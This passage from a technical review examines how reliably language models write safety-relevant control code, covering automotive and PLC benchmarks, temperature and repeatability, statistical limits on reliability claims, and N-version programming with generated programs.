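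An earlier comparison of C++ code has similar problems. Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, asked five chatbots to write a checksum program. The number of violations ranged from 13 for DeepSeek to 67 for Meta AI, but DeepSeek's program was the only one that did not compile. Of ChatGPT's 18 violations, 12 came from a single line of test data. Each chatbot wrote only one program, so the ranking could change if someone repeated the experiment.

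The most realistic code comes from the automotive company AUMOVIO. Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *Generation and Verification*, had models write 822 functions from its production software and checked them against rules inspired by MISRA and another automotive standard. In C, the best model broke an average of 1.22 rules per function, while the engineers' own code broke 2.45. In C++, the engineers' code broke fewer rules than the best model's, averaging 0.84 per function compared with 1.25.

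Zinovyeva and colleagues warn against concluding that the models write safer C. Their checker searches for patterns in the text, so it counts a violation if a function does not check that a pointer (a memory address) is valid, even when another part of the program already checks it. Models tend to add such checks everywhere, which improves their score but makes the code longer and its timing harder to predict. The study did not compile or run any of the functions. Nine AUMOVIO developers tried the assistant for two weeks, and only one said its code always followed the rules.

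### Settings, languages and models

The studies differ in how much they can say about repeatability.

| Study | Language | Attempts per model and task | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouri and colleagues (first study) | Python | 20 | Not reported |
| Kirchner and Knoll | C++ | 3, each with many corrections | Not reported |
| Patil and colleagues | C | 1 for each version of the requirements | 0.8 |
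| Öztop | C | 3 | Not set (web interface) |
| Umer | C++ | 1 | Not set (web interface) |

None of these studies compares results at different temperatures. Patil and colleagues tried several values but published results only for 0.8. It is therefore unknown how temperature zero would have affected GPT-4's success rate on cruise control, which was 6 in 20. The model might have written a working program nearly every time or hardly ever, as GPT-3.5 did both at temperature zero in the experiment with 60 question templates.

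The Volvo researchers chose Python partly because it is unsuitable for the final software, so nobody could paste the generated code into a vehicle. Python also avoids some of the hardest parts of production C, such as managing memory directly. A working Python controller shows that the model can write working logic for the driving task, but not that it can write the same controller for a car's computer. The seven scenarios also do not include a faulty sensor.

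The models are also old. The GPT-4 version in the Volvo tests dates from April 2024, and some papers from 2026 still use small models of a similar age. For example, *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code* (Sriram, Pradhan and Saha, 2026) tested models including CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek Coder 1.3B on 5,000 C tasks. Feedback from analysis tools cut the share of CodeLlama's programs with security defects from 49% to 19%.

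Öztop tested newer models, including GPT-5.2. However, Öztop's report lists one of them as "Claude 5.5 Sonnet", apparently a misprint, and gives two different versions for Gemini. None of these studies includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4. Current models would probably do much better on the four driving functions.

Each run of the driving test in the second Volvo study took less than three minutes, including the correction and the simulations, so 20 runs fitted into an hour. With an open-weight model, an engineer could repeat the 20 runs at several temperatures to see how much temperature matters for the function being tested.

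## Tests of generated programs for industrial controllers

Programmable logic controllers, or PLCs, run the pumps, conveyors and presses in most factories. Two benchmarks from October 2026 test the code that language models write for them. The first compares a program's outputs with the correct ones at every step, and the second connects each program to a simulated machine. In both, many programs compiled but did not work correctly. The second also sent every request three times, and each model's success rate varied by 1.5 to 6.8 percentage points between runs.

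### One scan at a time

A PLC repeats the same cycle, called a scan, for as long as it is switched on. In each scan, it reads its inputs, runs the program once from top to bottom and sets its outputs. A scan might take 10 or 100 milliseconds. Engineers write many of these programs in Structured Text, a language similar to Pascal in which `:=` stores a value.

The program keeps stored values from one scan to the next, so the same reading can require different outputs. For example, the pump that stops when the level reaches 90% and restarts when it drops to 85% should be running at 87% if the level is rising, but off if it is falling. A test has to supply a sequence of readings to check this.

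The order of the lines also matters, because each assignment takes effect before the next line runs. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, give the example of a shift register that GPT-4o wrote. A shift register is a row of stored bits that all move along one place on a signal. A conveyor program might use one to remember which positions hold a box. Here the new input, D0, should go into Q0, while the old values of Q0, Q1 and Q2 move to Q1, Q2 and Q3. A correct program starts at the far end:

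```
Q3 := Q2;
Q2 := Q1;
Q1 := Q0;
Q0 := D0;
```

GPT-4o's program made the same four assignments in the opposite order:

```
Q0 := D0;
Q1 := Q0;
Q2 := Q1;
Q3 := Q2;
```

The first line overwrites Q0 before the second line copies it, so the second line copies the new value. The same happens in the third and fourth lines, so the value of D0 reaches all four bits in one scan. The table shows the test in which the error appeared, with the bits in order from Q0 to Q3 and D0 at 0 during the shift.

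| Scan | Signal | Correct outputs | GPT-4o's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Set all bits | 1111 | 1111 |
| 12 | Shift | 0111 | 0000 |
| 13 | None | 0111 | 0000 |
| 14 | Reset all bits | 0000 | 0000 |

The program compiles and finishes with the correct outputs. A reviewer could also easily miss the fault, because every line describes a move that the register is supposed to make. But a machine that acted on Q1 during scan 12 or 13 would do the wrong thing.

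### Checking every output after every scan

CycleBench, a benchmark built by Chen and colleagues, has 301 tasks based on existing Structured Text programs. The model receives a description of the required behaviour and the names of the inputs and outputs, but not the original program. The test software runs the original and generated programs with the same inputs and a simulated clock, and compares all their outputs after every scan. The model fails the task if any output differs. The tests cover 61,424 scans in total, though half the tasks have 15 scans or fewer.

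The first two columns of figures are for a single program written directly from the description. The last column is for CycleGen, the researchers' method for improving the results.

| Model | Compiled | Correct at every scan | Correct at every scan with CycleGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96.7% | 84.4% | 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.7% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 89.0% | 79.7% | 87.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 78.1% | 83.1% |
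| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 72.8% | 82.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 80.4% | 71.1% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 80.1% | 69.8% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 69.1% | 58.5% | 73.8% |
| All eight | 84.9% | 74.6% | 83.3% |

About 10% of the programs compiled but failed the behaviour test. The models succeeded on 87% of tasks whose original program had at most 20 lines, but only 49% of those with more than 80 lines.

The researchers examined 157 programs, written by five of the models, that ran to the end but gave wrong outputs. The largest group, 43, set an output wrongly or at the wrong point in the scan. Another 35 had errors in arithmetic or at boundaries, such as `>` in place of `>=`, and 25 had errors in timing or in the order of calls. One of those 25 controlled a light with a motion sensor. It ran its timer before giving the timer the current sensor reading, so the light came on one scan late.

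Most of these faults corrected themselves before the test ended. Checking only the final scan would have missed 98 of the 157, and checking the first, the last and every fifth scan would have missed 34. An engineer who sees a generated program finish in the right state therefore knows fairly little about what it did earlier in the run.

### Five programs instead of one

CycleGen first asks the model to write tests from the task description. In a separate conversation that does not include the tests, the model then writes five programs. If a program fails to compile, the model gets the error messages and one chance to repair it. CycleGen runs the programs that compile on the tests and keeps the one that does best. The model does not rewrite programs that fail tests.

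Most of the improvement came from having more programs to choose from. Generating five and taking the first that compiled raised the success rate from 74.6% to 79.9%. Compiler-guided repair brought it to 81.7%, and using tests to choose among the programs raised it to 83.3%. The whole process used more than nine times as many tokens as writing one program.

Choosing by tests may have added so little because the tests were often wrong. In a trial on 24 tasks, the original, correct program passed every test in only 75 of 138 usable sets. The same model also writes both the tests and the code, so it can make the same mistake in both.

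The five programs came from the same prompt at a temperature of 0.7, with a different seed for each. The published rates imply that in 128 of 2,408 combinations of task and model, the first program was unusable but a later one compiled and passed every test. The true number with both good and bad programs must be higher, because this count ignores the later programs whenever the first one compiled. Chen and colleagues say their results cannot show how much a second run would differ, because they scored one final program per task.

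### Programs connected to a simulated plant

CycleBench fixes its inputs in advance, whereas in a real plant the inputs depend on what the program has just done. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) gives the example of a program that closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and raises a lift. The commands are in the right order, but if the gripper takes longer to close than the program waits, the lift goes up without the workpiece.

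PLCWorld simulates the machine as well as the controller. After each scan, the simulated devices respond to the program's outputs, and their new positions determine what the sensors report next. It has 100 tasks, half about moving devices and half about handling materials. An easy task involves one function, such as gripping a product. A medium task links several functions of one job, and a hard task has independent jobs that share equipment or space. The simulator runs each program under several conditions, such as a slower gripper or a different starting position, for a total of 473 cases.

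A case counts as a success if the simulated plant reaches the required state in time, regardless of what the program reports. The simulator separately records any violation of a safety constraint, such as moving before the start signal.

Six models each wrote three programs per task, without tools, feedback or second attempts, which gave 1,419 cases per model. Kim and colleagues used each model's default temperature, so the results don't cover temperature zero.

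| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | All cases | Safety violations, among cases that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0% | 84.1% | 24.5% | 62.7% | 16.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.5% | 82.6% | 13.7% | 61.2% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.9% | 68.7% | 19.2% | 53.4% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.1% | 71.7% | 3.1% | 49.2% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 74.5% | 50.8% | 1.2% | 38.3% | 27.1% |
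| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 26.5% |

Every model did far worse on the hard tasks. Sharing equipment may not be the only reason, because the hard tasks also have many more signals. Hard motion tasks average 128 inputs and outputs, compared with about nine for easy ones. Lack of time was not the main problem, because when the researchers doubled the final deadlines and reran the same programs, no model's overall success rate rose by more than 1.4 percentage points.

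GPT-4o's score depended heavily on the benchmark. It got 73% of the CycleBench tasks right but only 2% of the PLCWorld cases. Most of its PLCWorld programs never ran because they failed an initial check of their syntax and declared inputs and outputs. It succeeded in 31 of the 219 cases that did run.

### Finishing the job and breaking a rule

Success and safety did not always go together. The table combines all 6,033 cases that ran, from all six models.

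| | No violation observed | At least one violation |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 3,545 | 242 |
| Task not completed | 1,217 | 1,029 |

About one completed task in sixteen (242 cases) involved a safety violation. In one motion task, for example, the program must not switch on a motor axis before it has accepted a request, even if the axis would not move. A program could break that rule in the first scan and still do the job correctly. If the benchmark had checked only the end result, it would have counted all 242 cases as successes.

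A low violation rate means little without the success rate, because a program that does nothing can avoid violations. For example, a pump that never starts cannot overfill the tank. More than half of the failures involved no violation. GPT-4o had no violations on the easy motion tasks that ran, but it completed only 8% of all the easy motion cases.

Kim and colleagues traced one harmless failure in detail. The program had to release a workpiece from a gripper onto a receiver. A sensor turns on once the receiver has the workpiece, but the program treated that signal as showing that the receiver was ready, and waited for it before opening the gripper. The sensor could turn on only after the gripper opened, so the program waited through all 1,600 scans.

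This program had already passed formal verification, but the properties it was checked against contained the same misreading of the sensor. GPT-5.5 wrote the program as part of an automated workflow that also generates those properties. The proof was valid, but it showed only that the program matched a mistaken description of the plant.

### Variation between three runs

The success rates for the three separate sets of programs were as follows.

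| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Largest difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.4% | 61.1% | 63.4% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.2% | 59.0% | 61.3% | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.0% | 55.0% | 49.3% | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 47.2% | 50.3% | 50.1% | 3.2 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 40.4% | 36.4% | 38.1% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.7% | 1.7% | 3.2% | 1.5 |

Kim and colleagues caution that three repetitions describe only the variation observed and are too few to establish how much a model varies in general.

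GPT-5.5 succeeded in 300 of the 473 cases in the first run and 300 in the third, but not necessarily the same 300. The paper does not report how often a case went from success to failure between runs. The researchers have released the programs and the results for each case, so a reader could work this out.

Large changes between runs may come from only a few programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 32 fewer cases in its third run than in its first. The same program runs under all the conditions of a task, and the hard material-handling tasks have about eight conditions each, so four or five worse programs could account for the whole drop.

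Even differences of this size can reverse a ranking. GPT-5.5 came out ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash over three runs, but comparing only GPT-5.5's second run with Flash's first would have put Flash ahead. The same problem affects PLCWorld's comparison of four automated workflows, each adapted to use GPT-5.5 and run once. The best workflow succeeded in 63.0% of cases, against 61.1% for the baseline, a single run of GPT-5.5 without a workflow. GPT-5.5's other two runs without a workflow reached 63.4%.

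### Earlier systems and other repeated tests

Two of those workflows come from the first attempts to make language models write dependable PLC code. In *LLM4PLC*, Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues (2024) combined a model with a grammar checker, a compiler and a verification tool. They reported that the success rate, meaning the share of 40 test programs that compiled with one attempt at each, rose from 47% to 72%. This rate does not measure how the programs behave. In *Agents4PLC*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) also verified the generated code itself. With GPT-4o, all 23 of their programs compiled, but only 8 of the 16 easy ones and 2 of the 7 medium ones passed verification. *AutoPLC* (2024) later reached 78.3% on the same set of tasks. *SemaPLC* (2026) added checks in a running controller and reports that its use inside a company cut PLC development time by 45% on average.

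Repeated runs are still unusual in this field. *Multi-Hardware Benchmarking of Open-Source Large Language Models with Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared ten models on 285 questions about an older PLC language, at a temperature of 0.7 with no fixed seed. It ran each model once in its main comparison. It checked only the form of the code, so a program that swapped the start and stop buttons would have passed.

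Chang and Khan (2026), in *Trace2ST*, repeated part of an experiment in which Claude reconstructed PLC programs from recordings of their inputs and outputs, as an engineer might need to do after losing the source code. They chose ten programs and had three fresh sessions of the model reconstruct each one. Of the 30 reconstructions, 29 matched the recording at the first check and the other matched at the second.

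This is much steadier than the results for programs written from requirements, probably because a recording of 4,000 scans leaves less room for interpretation than a written description. The reconstructions differed only in behaviour that the recording did not settle, which was also where most of the errors were. In the main experiment, 43 of 47 programs reproduced their recording exactly, but only 12 matched exactly on new inputs designed to trigger rare events. One pulse generator matched every scan of its recording but only 13% of the new scans. Repeated agreement on recorded inputs is therefore weak evidence about how a program handles a reset or fault that the recording never included.

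### From the simulator to the machine

Kim and colleagues tested their simulator against its own specifications. Correct reference programs succeeded in all 473 cases without a violation, and the simulator detected the intended fault in each of 542 deliberately faulty programs under at least one condition. Four engineers also reviewed the tasks, which led to 18 revisions. A program that fails in PLCWorld probably reflects a misunderstanding of the task, and an engineer would have good reason to reject it.

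Success in simulation may not carry over to a real machine. The researchers did not compare the simulated devices with measurements from physical equipment. The simulator leaves out contact forces and bending, and it checks only the safety constraints written into each task. The researchers state that a good result is not a safety certification and that each physical installation needs its own engineering review and tests.

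Simulator tests can also miss differences between programs that appear only outside the simulated conditions. In one easy task, the simulated gripper takes between 0.10 and 0.20 seconds to close. A program that waits 0.25 seconds would pass, and so would one that waits for the sensor to confirm the grip. If wear slows the real gripper to 0.30 seconds, the first program lifts too early but the second still works. A model that wrote the first program on one day and the second on another would look perfectly repeatable in the simulator.

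A program's behavior can also depend on the controller. The standard for Structured Text leaves some details to the manufacturer, including whether a length of time is converted to a number in seconds or in milliseconds, so a five-second delay could become 5 on one controller and 5,000 on another. Chang and Khan found that three of their programs behaved differently in two software versions of a PLC for this reason. Kim and colleagues saw the same discrepancy in 13 of 5,570 comparisons, though it never changed whether a case passed. CycleBench also runs on a simulated clock, so it cannot show whether a real PLC would finish each scan in time.

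Engineers draw many PLC programs as diagrams instead of writing them as text. *Generation of PLC Code using Large Language Models*, a June 2026 comparison of three models, found that the models made more errors in function block diagrams than in Structured Text. Results from the two October benchmarks, which use only Structured Text, may therefore be too optimistic for a plant that uses diagrams.

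Trials on physical equipment are rare. Fakih and colleagues ran one generated program on a tabletop model of a factory, where it operated the storage rack. Liu and colleagues loaded their programs onto a real control station but connected it to a simulated process. Neither group measured how often a newly generated program would work on the same equipment.

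## How many trials a reliability claim needs

If a model writes a working program in 20 out of 20 trials, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it succeeds on at least 86% of such requests. For three out of three, that lower limit is 37%. These limits apply to the model's success rate at writing programs, not to how often one saved program will fail while it runs a machine. For the most dangerous machines, no practical amount of testing can measure that failure rate. Running several generated programs side by side can reduce failures, but only if the programs differ, whereas an engineer who wants a repeatable model wants them to be alike.

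### What a run of successes proves

Suppose a model writes a working pump program with probability p, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that all n attempts work is then p multiplied by itself n times. A model with a true success rate of 80% would produce 20 successes in a row only about 1% of the time, so a run of 20 is good evidence that the rate is higher than that. A model with a rate of 90% would do it 12% of the time, so the same run can't rule out 90%. The 95% lower limit is the rate at which the run would have had exactly a 5% chance:

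$$p^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Successes, with no failures | Lower limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

If a long run of n trials produces no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Each extra "nine" in a reliability claim, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, therefore takes about ten times as many trials.

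The 95% means that someone who always calculates the limit this way will set it above the true rate at most one time in 20. The limit is not an estimate of the true rate, which may be well above it. When some attempts fail, the true rate may be higher or lower than the observed rate. For example, GPT-4 produced 6 working cruise control programs in 20 attempts, which is consistent with any true rate from about 12% to 54%.

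Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask how far to trust the next product of a method that has always succeeded. Someone who initially treats every success rate as equally likely should, after n successes and no failures, give the next attempt a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). That is 80% after three successes and 21/22, or about 95%, after 20. These figures are higher than the lower limits because they average over all the success rates that could have produced the run.

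### When 20 runs count as one

The formula assumes independent attempts, but at temperature zero the attempts may not be independent at all. If greedy decoding with fixed arithmetic writes the same pump program 20 times, the engineer has tested only one program, and if the first copy passes, the other 19 will too. The runs show that the set-up is repeatable, but as evidence of how well the model writes pump programs they count as one success, which gives a lower limit of 5%. On a shared server, where rounding occasionally changes the text, 20 runs are equivalent to somewhere between one and 20 independent observations, and the exact number is usually unknown.

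How much this matters depends on the claim. An engineer who will only send that exact prompt to the same set-up learns everything from the first run, but one who will reword the prompt, or ask for a tank that stops at 85%, needs evidence from varied requests. Five identical programs from each of four wordings would count as four observations rather than 20, giving a lower limit of 47%.

Sampling at a higher temperature brings the runs closer to independence, but still only for one prompt and one model version. Littlewood and Strigini point out that forecasts from past successes may be wrong because the sample was lucky or because the new product doesn't belong to the population the sample came from. A provider that redirects a model name to a different model causes the second problem, and no number of earlier runs protects against it.

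Test results can also share a cause, as when one bad program fails several PLCWorld cases at once. And if an engineer keeps rewriting a prompt until it gives ten successes in a row, those ten can't go into the formula, because the engineer chose that prompt for its good run. The count has to start again with new trials of the unchanged prompt.

### The model's fault rate and the program's failure rate

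Suppose a model writes 100 pump programs. Ninety never fail, and each of the other ten fails on one reading in 1,000. The chance that the model writes a faulty program is 10%. The average failure rate over all 100 programs is one reading in 10,000, but the program the engineer saves either never fails or fails ten times as often as that.

In the NASA report *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) compare the difference between one program and the average program to the difference between one hardware device and the average device of its type. An engineer who generates a program once and keeps it mostly needs evidence about that program, which comes from running the saved file for a long time. Generating many programs gives evidence about the average program.

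### Three billion hours

A running program can be treated in much the same way as a series of trials. If it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of t hours without a failure is e to the power −λt. Setting that chance to 5% gives the failure-free time needed for 95% confidence:

$$t = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

| Claim: fewer than one failure in | Failure-free hours needed | With one copy | With 1,000 copies |
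|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The last row is a real target for equipment on civil aircraft, for which Littlewood and Strigini cite a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. They note that this limit is not excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

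The copies in the last column must receive different, realistic inputs. A thousand copies of one program given the same readings will all do the same thing, so they add no more evidence than 20 identical texts from a model.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A test that seldom rejects a good program and seldom accepts one ten times worse would have to run until three failures had occurred. If 10,000 copies of a program that just met the target ran at once, this would take 342 years on average.

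They also examine the popular shortcut of fixing each fault as it appears, plotting the falling failure rate and extending the line. For one experimental program, the line reached the target failure rate after 23 fixes. But the last of those faults would appear so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing first finds the faults that often cause failures, so the faults that remain rarely cause them. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

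If an engineer has no prior information about a program, then after any period without failure there is an even chance that the program will run for the same period again without failing. A pump controller that has worked for 1,000 hours has a 50% chance of working for the next 1,000 and about a 9% chance of working for the next 10,000. To claim much more, the engineer needs other evidence, such as a mathematical proof.

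Testing can support modest reliability claims, especially for software that acts only on demand. For example, a cut-off that must stop the pump when a tank is nearly full needs about 30,000 simulated fillings without a failure to support a claim that it fails less than once in 10,000 demands. At a tenth of a second each, the simulations would take under an hour. Draft UK nuclear guidance from 1991, cited by Littlewood and Strigini, allowed designers to assume no better than one failure in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software.

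Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubt was now whether the simulator and the software that judges the outputs were correct. In the tank example, if the simulated water never settled at exactly 90%, the faulty `>` program would run for a billion hours without failing.

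### Why two programs fail together

Engineers protect against hardware failures by installing spares, and N-version programming applies the same idea to software. Several programs, each written independently from the same specification, run side by side, and a voter compares their outputs. The Airbus A310's slat and flap control system uses two programs and disconnects if their outputs differ by more than a set amount. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turn red when two programs disagree.

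Butler and Finelli consider three programs that each fail once in a million executions. If the failures were independent, the chance that at least two programs fail on the same execution would be about three in a trillion. At one execution per second, a majority vote would then fail about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the chance that the vote fails could range from zero to 1% per hour.

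Eckhardt and Lee explain why separately written programs don't fail independently. Some inputs are harder than others. For each input x, they define a quantity θ(x), now usually called its difficulty, as the share of all the programs that might be written which fail on x. A program picked at random fails with a probability equal to the average difficulty. Two programs picked independently both fail on x with probability θ(x) squared, so over all inputs

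$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

where E means the average over the inputs that occur in use. The last term, the variance, measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each hard input makes 10% of programs fail, and no program fails on the rest. On average, a program fails on 0.1 × 0.01, or one input in 1,000. Two programs chosen at random fail together on 0.1² × 0.01, or one input in 10,000. That is 100 times the rate of one in a million given by squaring the single-program average, because if the first program fails, the input must be hard, and the second program then has a 10% chance of failing too.

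The same single-program failure rate can therefore lead to very different results for a pair.

| How a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 arises | Both programs fail |
|---|---|
| Every input has a difficulty of 0.001 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% of inputs have a difficulty of 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% of inputs have a difficulty of 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

The bottom row describes a model that writes an identical program every time. An input that makes one copy fail makes them all fail, so a second copy doesn't improve reliability. The voter receives matching outputs even when they are wrong. Programs from a more repeatable model are therefore less useful for checking each other.

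Voting can increase the error rate. In the earlier softmax example, the model at temperature 1 writes `>` about 67% of the time, so a reading of exactly 90 has a difficulty of 0.67. A majority of three such programs gets that reading wrong 74% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee show that voting increases the error rate on any input that more than half of the programs get wrong, and that adding more programs increases it further.

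Even when voting helps, it can take many more programs than the simple calculation suggests. With a spread of difficulties that Eckhardt and Lee thought plausible, a system needed 17 programs, rather than the five given by the simple calculation, to bring its failure probability below one in a billion.

An engineer can have both repeatability and redundancy by generating varied programs once, with different models or at a higher temperature, and saving each file.

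### Twenty-seven students and 48 coding agents

The classic test of independence used human programmers. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), 27 students at two universities separately wrote the same program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs.

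Six programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the roughly 126 that their individual failure rates would imply if they failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is untrue with limited precision. More than one student overlooked a case in which three points lie on a straight line. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if the programs failed independently, not that it is useless.

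Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with language models in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They had 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language each produce one program from the original specification. Forty-eight programs passed the acceptance tests. When these were run on a million inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they failed independently.

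Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. They had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For a long, thin triangle, the first circle is much larger than the second. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different programming languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

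Voting still reduced failures on average, from 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one program that failed 10,469 times accounted for more than half of the single-program average, and any two good programs would outvote it. None of the 11 accepted programs written with OpenAI's Codex failed, so choosing one of those would have beaten the average group. But nobody could have picked them out using the 200 acceptance tests, because all 48 programs passed.

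*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with more varied tasks, in which 12 models wrote programs for 224 problems at a temperature of 0.6. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently. The figure was 27% when all three programs came from the same model, and 24% with five programs from one model.

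Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, and the tank rule also fails on edge cases. Using different models helped most, while changing the prompt had almost no effect, even with a request for an unconventional solution.

### Pairing models with models and with people

*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, July 2026) compared generated programs with thousands written by people before language models were common. The programs were for three tasks from a programming contest site. One task was to find the longest sequence produced by a simple arithmetic rule called 3n+1. Another, Factovisors, was to determine whether one number divides the factorial of another. The third, Factors and Factorials, was to find the prime factors of a factorial.

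Fourteen models, five commercial and nine open-weight, wrote the programs in C, C++, Java and Pascal. The researchers used temperatures of 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5 where the model supported them. They requested 100 programs for each combination of model, language and temperature, a total of 24,800 per task. They kept every generated program that passed at least one test, but only the first valid human program by each author in each language.

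| Task | Tests | Generated programs kept | Passed every test | Human programs kept | Passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 | 5,000 | 17,852 | 64% | 15,295 | 52% |
| Factovisors | 5,000 | 16,263 | 36% | 935 | 59% |
| Factors and Factorials | 99 | 6,385 | 19% | 2,840 | 74% |

The researchers then paired programs and counted a failure only when both were wrong on the same test. This suits a machine with a safe state. For example, a pump could stop whenever either program outputs a stop command, though some stops would be unnecessary. They measured success by dividing the average failure rate of single programs by that of pairs, so a value of 1 means pairing gave no gain.

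To study more reliable programs, Almeida and colleagues discarded the worst ones until the average failure rate reached a chosen level. These are the results for 3n+1 at an average of one failure in 10,000.

| Pair | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Two human programs | 168 times |
| Two programs from a mixed pool | 561 times |
| Two generated programs | 3,345 times |
| One human and one generated program | 6,342 times |
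| Two programs that fail independently | 10,000 times |

Pairing a human program with a model's worked best here because people and models found different inputs hard. On 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, about 43% of human programs failed, but only about 2.5% of programs from commercial models did. The probability that a pair from two sources fails is the average, over inputs, of the product of the two sources' θ values. If one source is strong where the other is weak, that average can fall below the figure for independent failures, as it did for some human–model pairs on 3n+1.

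The other tasks were less favourable. On Factovisors, at an average of one failure in 100,000, the improvement was 212 times for two human programs, 119 for two generated programs and 407 for one of each. Independent failures would have given 100,000 times. On Factors and Factorials at the same level, the improvement was 2,093 times for human pairs and 1,206 for generated pairs. Commercial models did badly on 98 of the 99 tests in that task, possibly because they got the output format wrong. If so, many models misread one specification in the same way.

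Mixing languages sometimes helped a great deal. For 3n+1, at an average failure rate of one in 20,000, pairing generated C++ and Java programs improved reliability by a factor of 44,378, more than twice what would be expected if the programs failed independently. The factor for equivalent pairs of human-written programs was 193. Pascal was harder to use because about two-thirds of the generated Pascal programs for 3n+1 failed every test or did not compile. This is discouraging for PLCs because their Structured Text language resembles Pascal.

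These very large numbers need careful interpretation. A program that fails any of 5,000 tests has a failure rate of at least one in 5,000, so the average failure rate can be one in 100,000 only if at least 95% of the programs pass every test. Most pairs then contain such a program, and the improvement would be at least 20 times even if every faulty program failed on exactly the same inputs. An engineer with the same tests could get that part of the benefit by keeping one program that passes them all. Almeida and colleagues give a similar warning about a human–model pairing that scored 2.9 million, where nearly all the reliability came from the human program.

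The temperature results avoid this problem because they include all the programs kept, good and bad. For pairs of generated programs, the improvement rose with temperature on two tasks, reaching 3.5 times for 3n+1 and 4.7 times for Factovisors at a temperature of 1.5. On Factors and Factorials, it stayed near 1.15 times. Higher temperatures also produced fewer usable programs, with the number for Factovisors falling from 3,723 at 0.5 to 1,964 at 1.5.

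When a human wrote one program in the pair, the improvement stayed at about 2.3 times for 3n+1, 8.2 for Factors and Factorials and 15.2 for Factovisors, whatever the model's temperature. Almeida and colleagues attribute this to a fundamental difference between human and model failures, but the failure rate of human programs alone may explain it. If 43% of human programs fail on most of the tests that matter, a human-written program would catch 57% of a model's failures, whatever they are. The improvement would then be 1/0.43, or about 2.3 times, as it was for 3n+1.

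The study did not test temperature zero, so it can't show how much diversity remains at that setting. Its tasks are small, public contest problems that the models may have seen in training, and none involves a machine with stored state.

### Redundancy does not shorten the test

Even when two programs work well together, a reliability claim needs evidence that they do. Butler and Finelli show that a voted system can't be more reliable than its rate of shared failures allows. A claim of one failure in a billion hours therefore requires showing that shared failures are at least that rare, which takes as long as testing a single program to the same standard.

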